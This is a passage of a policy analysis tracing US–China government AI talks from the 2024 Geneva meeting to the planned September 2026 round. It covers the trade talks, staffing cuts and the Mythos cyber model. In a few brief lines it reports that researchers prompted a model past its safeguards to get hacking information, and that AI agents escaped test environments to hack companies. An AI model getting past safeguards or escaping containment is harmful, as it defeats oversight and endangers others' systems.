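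In Lima, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. In his view, the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and agreeing on a basic principle was a place to start. He later described the agreement to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal". This is a reasonable case for the statement as a first step, but it also means that much of the statement's value depended on further talks, and the presidents did not arrange any. Both readouts call the AI dialogue "candid and constructive", but neither mentions a second round, which the Chinese ministry had announced less than three months before. Sullivan told reporters, "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps."

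### Why the second round never happened

Neither government announced that it had cancelled the second round, and neither published a reason. Former American officials have since described how the Chinese side approached the talks, but they have not fully explained why the round did not take place. Sullivan gave the most direct account, telling the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi believed cooperation was needed and authorised it, but that their "level of urgency was considerably lower than ours". He said they saw it as a process that would play out over time. Other explanations are largely inferred from dates and from what officials said about other matters.

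The calendar explains much of why no second round took place. Sullivan left Beijing just under ten weeks before the US election. The first round had taken place three and a half months after Sullivan and Wang agreed in Bangkok to hold a meeting in the spring. At the same pace, a round agreed in late August would have fallen in mid-December, about five weeks before Biden left office. Chinese officials would have had little reason to hurry to meet an outgoing administration. Sullivan said in August that he had not specifically discussed the election with Xi or Wang, but said that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as "sensitive periods". No Chinese official has said on the record that China chose to wait.

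The two governments continued to do some business after the election. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, noted that the Lima meeting produced some significant outcomes even though Biden was a lame duck. But it is easier for two presidents to approve a sentence their advisers have already negotiated than for a dozen agencies to prepare a day of technical talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, define danger thresholds and authorise follow-up, approval by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". It identifies the turnover of senior American officials every four years as a particular difficulty. The paper was written with later talks in mind, but its argument fits the autumn of 2024 well. Both governments had endorsed a second round, but there is little sign that anyone was responsible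 for arranging it.

American disappointment with Geneva is better documented, since four participants described it, but it is a less convincing explanation for why no second round took place. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva meeting "stalled", and connect this with the mismatch between the delegations. Yet American officials kept asking for more talks, Fick in June, Sullivan in August and Burns in September. Their disappointment may explain why Burns wanted a "deeper" discussion, and perhaps why Sullivan left AI off his list of priorities, but it does not show that the United States refused to meet.

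Chinese officials remained angry about export controls throughout this period. In August, Wang Yi called on the United States to stop its "suppression of China" in trade and technology. Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" on the subject and said the Chinese took the same position in private as in public. In Lima, Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a small number of advanced technologies. Sullivan replied in his briefing that the administration would keep the policy until the end of its term and urge its successor to continue it.

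Chinese officials therefore had little prospect of using a second round to win changes to the controls. Singer writes that "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. That probably made the talks less attractive to China. But Wang made his complaint at the same meeting where he agreed to a second round, so the controls in place in August did not make him refuse. The further American chip rules of December 2024 and January 2025 came too late to explain why no second round had taken place by the Lima meeting, though they are unlikely to have helped in the last weeks.

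Disagreement over the agenda is harder to separate from these other causes. Burns wanted to discuss military AI. The Chinese side seems to have cared more about the wider relationship, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the one it took in earlier climate talks. If that is right, announcing that the talks would continue already gave China part of what it wanted, and the meeting itself could wait. But no public record shows the two governments exchanging draft agendas for a second round, so we can't tell whether they argued about an agenda or never discussed one.

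The dispute over Taiwan was serious, but it is the weakest of the usual explanations for why the second round did not take place. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to the island, yet six weeks later it agreed to another round on AI. Wang again told Sullivan to stop arming Taiwan, but he did not make the AI talks conditional on this. China publicly announced when it suspended a dialogue to punish the United States that summer, and it made no such announcement about the AI talks.

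Judging by the evidence, the plan for a second round more likely lapsed than was blocked by either government. Both were willing to hold one, but the Chinese felt little urgency, the Americans had other priorities for their last months, and the dispute over chips gave neither side much hope of a better meeting than the first. The talks might have survived a delay if the election had been a year away, but with only ten weeks left, the delay ended them.

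### The handover to the Trump administration

Biden could not commit his successor to any of this. In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied, adding that the new team would make its own decisions, as every new administration does. In its second account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was ready for dialogue with the incoming government, but did not mention AI in that context.

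Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he advised Trump's team to "pick up that dialogue". He found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, Siddiqui and colleagues published their list of promising subjects for US–China talks on AI. They counted one round of official talks and a growing number of unofficial ones.

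## Trade war and truce without AI talks, January 2025 to April 2026

The Trump administration neither cancelled the Geneva dialogue nor scheduled a second round. In Axios' *A chilling, "catastrophic" warning* (2025), published two days before the inauguration, Sullivan publicly gave much the same advice he had given the new team privately. He said Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as earlier governments had done for nuclear weapons. By April, according to Sandia National Laboratories, the administration had not indicated whether it would continue AI talks with China.

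Chinese scholars describe the dialogue as interrupted, not finished. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says that the two governments did not launch the second round as planned after Trump's return, "but the high-level consensus remains". "As planned" overstates the arrangements, since nobody had set a date. But if the presidents' 2023 agreement still stood, China could return to the subject at any time without arguing again about whether to talk. Both sides lacked urgency, as Chinese officials do not seem to have pressed publicly for a date in 2025.

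The two governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this "remarkable" given the speed of AI development and the number of incidents involving advanced systems. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### What happened to the American offices

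The two American offices that had run the Geneva dialogue both lost people in 2025. In early April, Trump fired several NSC officials, reportedly after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. One of them was David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, according to *Trump purges several national security advisers* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). Chhabra held the same post under Biden when he led the delegation to Geneva. In May, Trump put Secretary of State Marco Rubio in charge of the NSC staff as well, as acting national security adviser.

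On 11 July, the State Department dismissed all five civil servants in the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Center had been acting head of this office, which coordinated American diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Some career diplomats remained there, but their future was unclear. The department also fired between nine and eleven people from the cyber and digital policy bureau that Fick had led, and moved the bureau lower in the hierarchy.

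The department had told Congress that the cyber bureau would take over the envoy's work. But FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reported that some employees learned the department was also laying off the colleagues in other offices to whom they were handing their work. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the envoy's office, said she understood the case for removing overlaps but had not expected the department to lay off its AI teams. She argued that a White House that made AI a priority would still need staff to carry out its policy abroad. A department spokesperson replied that many of the offices were outdated or duplicated others, and that the department was keeping essential staff.

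These cuts made it harder to revive the talks in their old form, because by the second half of 2025 a president who wanted another Geneva meeting would have had to find new people to prepare it. But the cuts cannot explain why the dialogue lapsed, since the administration had already gone almost six months without using the people it had.

Responsibility for AI had meanwhile moved to White House advisers whose main concern was American industry. On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered three officials to write a national AI plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser; and the national security adviser. Kratsios described the order at an event held by CSIS, a Washington research institute, which published the transcript as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).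 None of the three was specifically assigned to talk to China about AI.

### Two plans in one week

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities", and promised to block such efforts, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He did not name China in that passage, but most listeners probably understood that he meant it. He also warned against "excessive regulation", as Fox News (2025) reported. Unlike China, the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's closing declaration.

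Sandia National Laboratories took the speech as a sign that the administration might move away from making AI rules in large international groups. That did not rule out talks with China alone, which would have required the United States to commit to much less. Still, the United States had little reason to offer China friendly talks on AI while accusing it of stealing American AI.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its section on diplomacy and security calls for selling American AI to allies, enforcing export controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It does not propose talks with China.

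A week later, Kratsios told the CSIS audience that the Biden administration had been "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning the danger that AI could destroy humanity. He also said that when governments were setting up AI safety institutes, "no one could really define what safety was". One American aim in Geneva had been to compare definitions of safety, so Kratsios was complaining about the kind of problem the dialogue was meant to address.

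However, Kratsios said the government had an important duty to find out whether AI models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as long as this did not dominate policy. The administration also kept the US AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to work out how to measure what models can do. American officials therefore still had risks they could discuss with China, and some staff who understood those risks.

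China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan seeks international coordination on testing AI for risks, responding to incidents and making systems more transparent, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. It would base this work on the United Nations and consensus among governments. The same day, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that China wanted to set up a world AI cooperation organisation. The Chinese government suggested basing the organisation's headquarters in Shanghai.

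The two plans conflict most directly over who should make the rules. China proposed a new international body that it would host, while the United States had just promised to reduce China's influence in existing ones. The plans differ less on risks, since both support testing advanced models. The Chinese plan also includes incident response, which later became the subject of the most concrete agreement between the two governments.

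Werbach (2025) explains in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the American change of approach mattered because Trump's advisers believed the AI race could be won. Biden's officials had thought the United States could lead but not necessarily win for good, so it made sense to them to manage the risks that both countries would continue to face. If the race can be won, safety measures matter mainly for their effect on who wins, and talks with the competitor look like a distraction.

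But Werbach, a professor of business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, also thought the two countries might be closer than they seemed. The Trump administration accepted more business between American and Chinese technology companies than Biden's had, and Werbach thought the two governments could still cooperate on the safety of the most advanced models. China had also set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that year. The main obstacle he saw was that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are also useful to armies and intelligence agencies, and neither government was likely to give them up.

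The belief in an AI race lasted well into 2026. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, still saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race". Yet within days the Trump administration had agreed to hold such talks. Its published policy had made a dialogue unattractive but had never prohibited one.

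### Tariffs and five rounds of talks

While AI diplomacy was stalled, the two governments nearly cut off trade with each other. Trump imposed an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and another 10% in March, blaming China for the supply of chemicals used to make fentanyl. After he announced tariffs on most of the world in April, each government retaliated against the other's increases until the new American tariffs on China reached 145% and the Chinese ones 125%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Few goods remain profitable to trade at such tariff rates, so both governments soon had strong reasons to negotiate.

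Bessent and He Lifeng first met for trade talks in Geneva, almost exactly a year after the AI meeting there, though the two meetings were unconnected. The talks produced what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) calls the first joint statement on trade with China "in many years". Four more rounds followed before the presidents met.

| Round in 2025 | Main result |
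|---|---|
| Geneva, 10–11 May | Both governments cut tariffs by 115 percentage points, 24 of them only for 90 days, and agreed to keep meeting |
| London, 9–10 June | A framework for carrying out the Geneva terms, after disputes over rare earths and American technology controls |
| Stockholm, 28–29 July | Progress towards extending the truce, which both governments did on 11 August |
| Madrid, 14–15 September | A framework for putting the American business of the video app TikTok under US-led ownership |
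| Kuala Lumpur, 25–26 October | Outline terms for the presidents to approve |

None of these published results includes AI safety or a return to the Geneva dialogue. Officials met in Stockholm five days after the United States published its AI plan and two days after China published its own, yet they reported only progress towards extending the tariff truce. The talks came closest to AI in Madrid, where negotiators discussed TikTok, which depends on an algorithm that learns what each user likes to watch. However, their concern was who would own and control the app, not the risks of the technology.

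The presidents' phone calls followed the same pattern. After the 5 June call, which helped bring about the London round, Trump wrote that the conversation had been "almost entirely" about trade. His summary of the 19 September call covered trade, fentanyl, the war in Ukraine and TikTok.

Military officials did not make up for the lack of talks. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called China a potentially imminent threat but said the United States did not want a conflict. *Pacific Dialogue*, a chronicle of the year's contacts from the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls this a "sharp exchange". China sent a delegation led by a major general instead of its defence minister.

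The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn. In late September, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. China announced much wider controls on rare earths on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November. Bessent and He Lifeng agreed on the outline of a compromise in Kuala Lumpur less than a week before the tariff was due to take effect.

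### What Xi said about AI in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting in person since 2019 (Mo and Zhang, 2025, *Xi, Trump chart course for Sino-US ties*). Under the terms in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend its October controls, buy American soybeans and restrict exports of fentanyl ingredients. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points, keep other increases suspended until 10 November 2026 and suspend the new blacklist rule for a year. The document covers goods as specific as sorghum and hardwood logs, but it does not mention AI.

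In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi sees "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He asks the "competent departments" to strengthen their exchanges. This is the first known time in Trump's second term that either president proposed to the other that they cooperate on AI.

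Xi's proposal was modest. He did not mention the Geneva dialogue, suggest a date or name any danger, and he placed AI among practical matters for ministries, much as he had at Woodside. The readout reports no reply from Trump on AI. Its final paragraphs, which set out what both presidents agreed, list the economy, trade, energy and "other fields", a phrase broad enough that it might include AI.

According to some later accounts, more than this happened at Busan. Fudan University scholars write that "both sides expressed their commitment" to AI cooperation, but this is not in the Chinese readout itself. It is fairer to say that Xi made an offer and, as far as is publicly known, Trump did not take it up. The offer was still of some use because it showed that the Chinese government wanted the presidents to discuss AI, and Chinese officials could cite it when they prepared the next meeting.

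The contrast with fentanyl helps explain why talks on AI got no further. Biden had presented cooperation on fentanyl and the AI talks together as results of the Woodside summit. Trump then imposed tariffs over fentanyl, which gave Chinese officials a reason to negotiate about it at every round. In Busan, he reduced those tariffs in return for Chinese action. Neither government had attached a penalty or reward to AI safety, so it could drop off the agenda without costing anyone money.

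Two days later, after Trump had gone home, Xi used the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, also in South Korea, to promote China's proposed world AI organisation. China was therefore seeking both AI cooperation with the United States and an international body outside American control, just as in 2024 it had combined bilateral talks with support for the United Nations.

### How the trade talks became the main channel

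The joint statement of May 2025 set up a mechanism for further trade talks and named He Lifeng to lead them for China, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. The Geneva dialogue on AI had never had such an arrangement. The presidents had agreed only that officials would meet, and left others to work out who, when and how often.

The truce also forced the negotiators to keep meeting because, unlike the AI talks, the trade talks had deadlines. Each tariff suspension had an expiry date, first in August and then in November, and tariffs would have risen again if the negotiators had missed one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025) cites "multiple rounds of productive negotiations" as grounds for the August extension.

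Both leaders also publicly backed the trade negotiators, approving work that the officials had already done. In Busan, Xi asked the two teams to settle the remaining details as soon as possible and to keep shortening the "list of problems". He Lifeng attended the meeting. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the teams' results the same day.

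Other officials stayed in contact. Wang Yi also attended in Busan, and he had met Rubio in Kuala Lumpur on 11 July, the day of the State Department layoffs. But these meetings were not regularly scheduled, and Rubio had no AI team like the one that had prepared the first Geneva meeting. Only the trade teams met repeatedly at a high level with instructions from both presidents to reach agreements.

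The trade talks had also grown far beyond tariffs. In August, the White House said they dealt with "national security concerns" as well as trade, and by October they covered TikTok, drugs, shipbuilding and technology controls. American officials had refused to bargain over those controls in Geneva in 2024. Now Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that the administration was relaxing its approach to them while it looked for leverage in the trade talks, and in Busan the administration agreed to suspend one of the controls. The trade talks were a better forum than the old dialogue for Chinese officials who had always wanted to discuss AI together with technology restrictions.

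This posed a risk for AI safety, because a trade negotiator's first duty is to protect the agreement, and a warning or complaint about AI could endanger it. In December 2025, the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a series of hacks that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Officials had raised concerns about the sanctions, apparently fearing for the truce. The case showed that the administration was willing to hold back on a serious security matter when trade relations were at stake, though it did not involve an AI incident.

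No document from 2025 assigns AI to the trade teams. The change was gradual and became visible only before the Beijing summit, when Reuters reported that those teams were coordinating AI issues. Scholars at Fudan University considered this practical because the trade channel was "relatively frequent and stable". They expected it to shift the dialogue towards trade-related questions, including export controls. The AI exchanges of September 2026 took place during the trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

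### Preparing for Beijing

The Busan meeting also led to plans for more meetings. Trump said he looked forward to visiting China early in 2026, and he invited Xi to the United States. China was due to host the Asia-Pacific summit that year and the United States the G20, so the presidents could expect to meet up to four times in twelve months. Officials would need results to announce at each meeting, and soybeans and tariffs would not provide enough. This improved the chances that they would return to subjects neglected since 2024, including AI.

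Fudan University's scholars report that the two governments repeatedly postponed the visit because of "external factors such as the international situation", and Trump did not arrive until 13 May. There is little evidence that either government was preparing to put AI on the agenda more than a few weeks before the visit. The public calls for new talks came from people outside government.

Two appeals for cooperation on AI came from China, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called directly for the two governments to revive their official dialogue at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation against catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but Zhao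 works for a state institution and Fu is well connected. They would probably not have made such appeals abroad if the leadership had firmly opposed the idea.

American officials were still more concerned about theft. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that in April 2026 the White House science and technology office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, which gives the copy much of the original's ability at a small part of the cost. The office also said the actors were deliberately removing the original models' safety protections. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice.

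In the same month, the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to break into computer systems. This alarmed officials in both capitals, and they began quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan, who had found Trump's team uninterested during the transition, said in May that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

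## The agreement to resume talks, May to August 2026

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release it to the public. In the company's own tests, Mythos found hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites reports that the model might also be able to build working "exploit chains", in which an attacker uses several flaws in sequence to take control of a system. Few people have the skill to do this by hand, which has protected many badly defended systems.

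Anthropic let a small group of vetted companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, MacCarthy and Schonander report. It included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese engineers therefore could not use Mythos to look for flaws before attackers did. Their lack of access raised concerns that criminals could use the technology to break into Chinese software and financial systems, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

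### Why officials in Washington changed their minds

A Treasury secretary came to lead on AI because of the threat to banks. About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vance questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about what would happen if AI systems helped attackers, according to a CNBC report relayed by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that on 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

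Bessent then advised his colleagues that the government should review future models before companies released them, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Hassett went further and suggested an approval process like the one for new medicines. Less than a year earlier, Kratsios had mocked the Biden administration's worries about AI, and many in the industry still shared his view. Neil Chilson, a policy researcher, said of Hassett's idea that "China must be cheering", according to Mitchell (2026), *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi*. The White House soon assured companies that any review would be voluntary.

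The reason for talks with China was that Chinese models were not far behind. Amodei put the gap at six to twelve months, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months. On those estimates, keeping Mythos away from criminals would protect American banks for a year at most, unless China restricted its own models too. Chinese developers also publish most of their models as open models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge.

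The newsletter Geopolitechs also infers a commercial motive. If the United States made its companies wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up faster, so American officials would want China to adopt similar reviews. The belief in an AI race had made talks unattractive in 2025, but it could now be a reason to hold them. Bessent did not give this reason in public. He spoke about keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists.

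Sacks's change of role also helped Bessent take charge. Sacks had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March 2026 and become co-chair of an advisory council, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Bessent already met Chinese officials regularly about trade, and the threat to banks fell within his department's responsibilities.

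### Reports of a new dialogue

On 24 April, a Treasury official told the press that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. Three American researchers were in China that week to discuss the danger of people losing control of AI systems. They write in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they found a basis for structured talks between the two countries.

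On 6 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering regular official talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. The possible subjects were AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The governments were also discussing a hotline. China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister, but had not formally named a counterpart to Bessent, according to Reuters's summary of the report.

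Republic World reported on the day Trump arrived that the Chinese government had suggested a formal mechanism with Bessent as the American leader. Governments rarely suggest who should lead for the other side, but China had good reasons to prefer Bessent. He had negotiated a truce that both presidents valued, and he did not run the department that enforces the chip controls. Published accounts do not show whether China made its suggestion before or after American officials first raised the subject. Xi had already offered cooperation on AI in Busan, five months before Mythos, so the model cannot have been the only reason for China's interest.

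Rush Doshi, who had led earlier negotiations on AI, told the Journal, repeating a familiar complaint, that China had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. Putting finance officials in charge would not solve that problem, but it would bring in people who had to worry about attacks on banks.

The Chinese government was cautious in public. When a reporter asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, the foreign ministry said it had no information. Three days later, a senior American official said the summit was a chance to "open up a conversation" about an AI channel, whose form was "yet to be determined". Both governments favoured the idea, but they began the Beijing summit without an agreed plan.

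### What the leaders said in Beijing

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and held talks with Xi on the 14th. Neither government has published a detailed account of what the two men said about AI. Most of what is known comes from American television interviews.

Of the two Americans who spoke about it, Bessent was the more definite. He told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He said talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Awesome Capital quotes him as doubting that the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also said the United States would put American best practices and values into AI and "then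 roll those out to the world".

Bessent's explanation is only partly convincing. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved very little, so a lead alone does not produce useful talks. By 2026, however, the leading model could do something that frightened both governments. Sullivan thought in May that China's "level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". Remler, the former State Department official, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". This supports Bessent's belief that being behind made China more interested, but the American government's own interest came from fear that its lead was short. Bessent's explanation also let him present talks with a rival to Americans as a sign of strength.

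Trump was vaguer about what they had agreed. When Fox News asked whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails, he said they had talked about it, but that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while competing. Moments later he said, "we want to have some guardrails," according to the exchange published by Geopolitechs. On the flight home he said the two leaders had talked about "possibly" working together on guardrails. His trade representative, Greer, said chip controls had not been a major topic.

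Trump also said he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had replied by talking about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters, according to CSIS. The exchange helps explain why Bessent spoke only of non-state actors. The two governments hack each other and neither intends to stop, but both would be worse off if criminals could do the same. A dialogue about criminals lets them discuss dangerous models without discussing their own spying, but it leaves out the attackers best able to use such models.

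### An announcement from one side

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, published on 17 May, announces a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment, and lists purchases of aircraft, beef and poultry. It does not mention AI. The omission is odd because Bessent had named the planned talks on AI protocols as one of the summit's three "most important achievements", together with those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

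China formally announced the agreement on 19 May. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not give a date, an agenda or participants' names, and the United States issued no matching statement at the time.

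Guo's announcement and Bessent's interview leave little doubt that the leaders had agreed to talk. Guo and Bessent differed about the purpose of the talks, much as their governments had at Woodside. Bessent wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Guo said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" and did not mention criminals or any other specific danger.

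The American document may have omitted the agreement because the White House had not settled its position. Trump's Fox News interview suggests this, since he both supported guardrails and doubted them. The omission may also simply reflect the document's purpose, which was to advertise exports to farmers and manufacturers. The only formal record of the agreement that spring was Chinese.

### Preparations from June to August

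Bessent said in May that meetings could begin "within the next four to eight weeks", but they did not. In June, the American government was busy with the question of who should have access to American models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), researchers at Amazon then used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, reportedly in part because of concern about unauthorised Chinese access. The company withdrew Fable from the public altogether. Officials later lifted the restrictions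 on Fable 5 but limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, call the episode a setback for stable American AI policy. It also complicated the coming talks. Export controls had previously affected mainly the chips and machines used to build AI, but the government had now applied them to a finished model. Bessent spoke of protecting both countries from criminals, but the June order treated Chinese users as part of the problem.

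At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi promoted open-source AI and promised training for developing countries. Quartz (2026) reported that he also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which listeners took as a reference to American chip controls. At the conference, 29 countries signed up to the AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed a year earlier.

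On 21 July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), relied on five unnamed sources, four of whom said Bessent would lead the American side. Preparations were at an early stage, and the governments had not yet settled the agenda, the location or the other participants.

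Analysts told Reuters that China wanted to discuss Mythos, how the United States would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open models. One source said that China wanted technical discussions with the Americans "rather than political talks". Two years earlier, American officials had made a similar complaint about the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Yet Brookings mentions a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, who would bring political authority but no technical knowledge. According to the Reuters source, Chinese officials planned to spend the next month deciding which ministries would take part.

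Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models because of worries about hacking. If they imposed these limits, China would voluntarily do part of what Bessent wanted. The limits would also be a considerable change for a government whose president had just promoted open-source AI in Shanghai.

Expectations for the meeting were low. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides might manage to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. If he was right, the new talks would begin roughly where the Geneva dialogue had begun.

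Trump confirmed on 23 July that he and Xi would discuss AI again in September. He added that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win", according to Asia Times (2026). Two days earlier, Bessent had avoided confirming the meeting and complained that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" of American ones, meaning traces of distillation.

Neither government published an agenda in August, but incidents continued. Kimmel mentions AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, and violent extremists who used AI to plan attacks. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that, by 7 September, the two governments were preparing to meet in the middle of the month and the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks.

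### How Chinese commentators explained the American interest

Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the Shanghai conference. The dates do not fit this explanation, since the presidents had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the conference. China had also proposed a mechanism of its own. Washington did worry about Chinese progress, but its concern about what criminals could do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos was at least as strong as its concern about losing customers to Chinese companies.

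Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, more plausibly saw the talks as a tactical move before the American midterm elections in November, after which the United States would return to containing China. He expected "toothless" clauses on managing risk and no American concession on technology. The election doesn't explain Bessent's alarm about banks, which dated from April and had little to do with voters. Chen's forecast about technology had better support, since American officials had refused to bargain over it in 2024 and critics at home were demanding that they refuse again.

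Chinese scholars had more detailed worries. According to Geopolitechs, some feared that joint testing of models would let American intelligence agencies examine Chinese companies' work. Others thought a two-country arrangement would damage China's standing as a representative of developing countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange test methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept being "folded passively into" rules the United States had written alone. That condition is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to roll out American values to the world.

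Even so, most of the Chinese experts who published around the summit wanted the talks to go ahead. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, used Mythos as an example of why the risks of general-purpose AI had become global. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead a response. Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and preferred talks on narrow subjects, including joint exercises and a way for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

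### The case for talking

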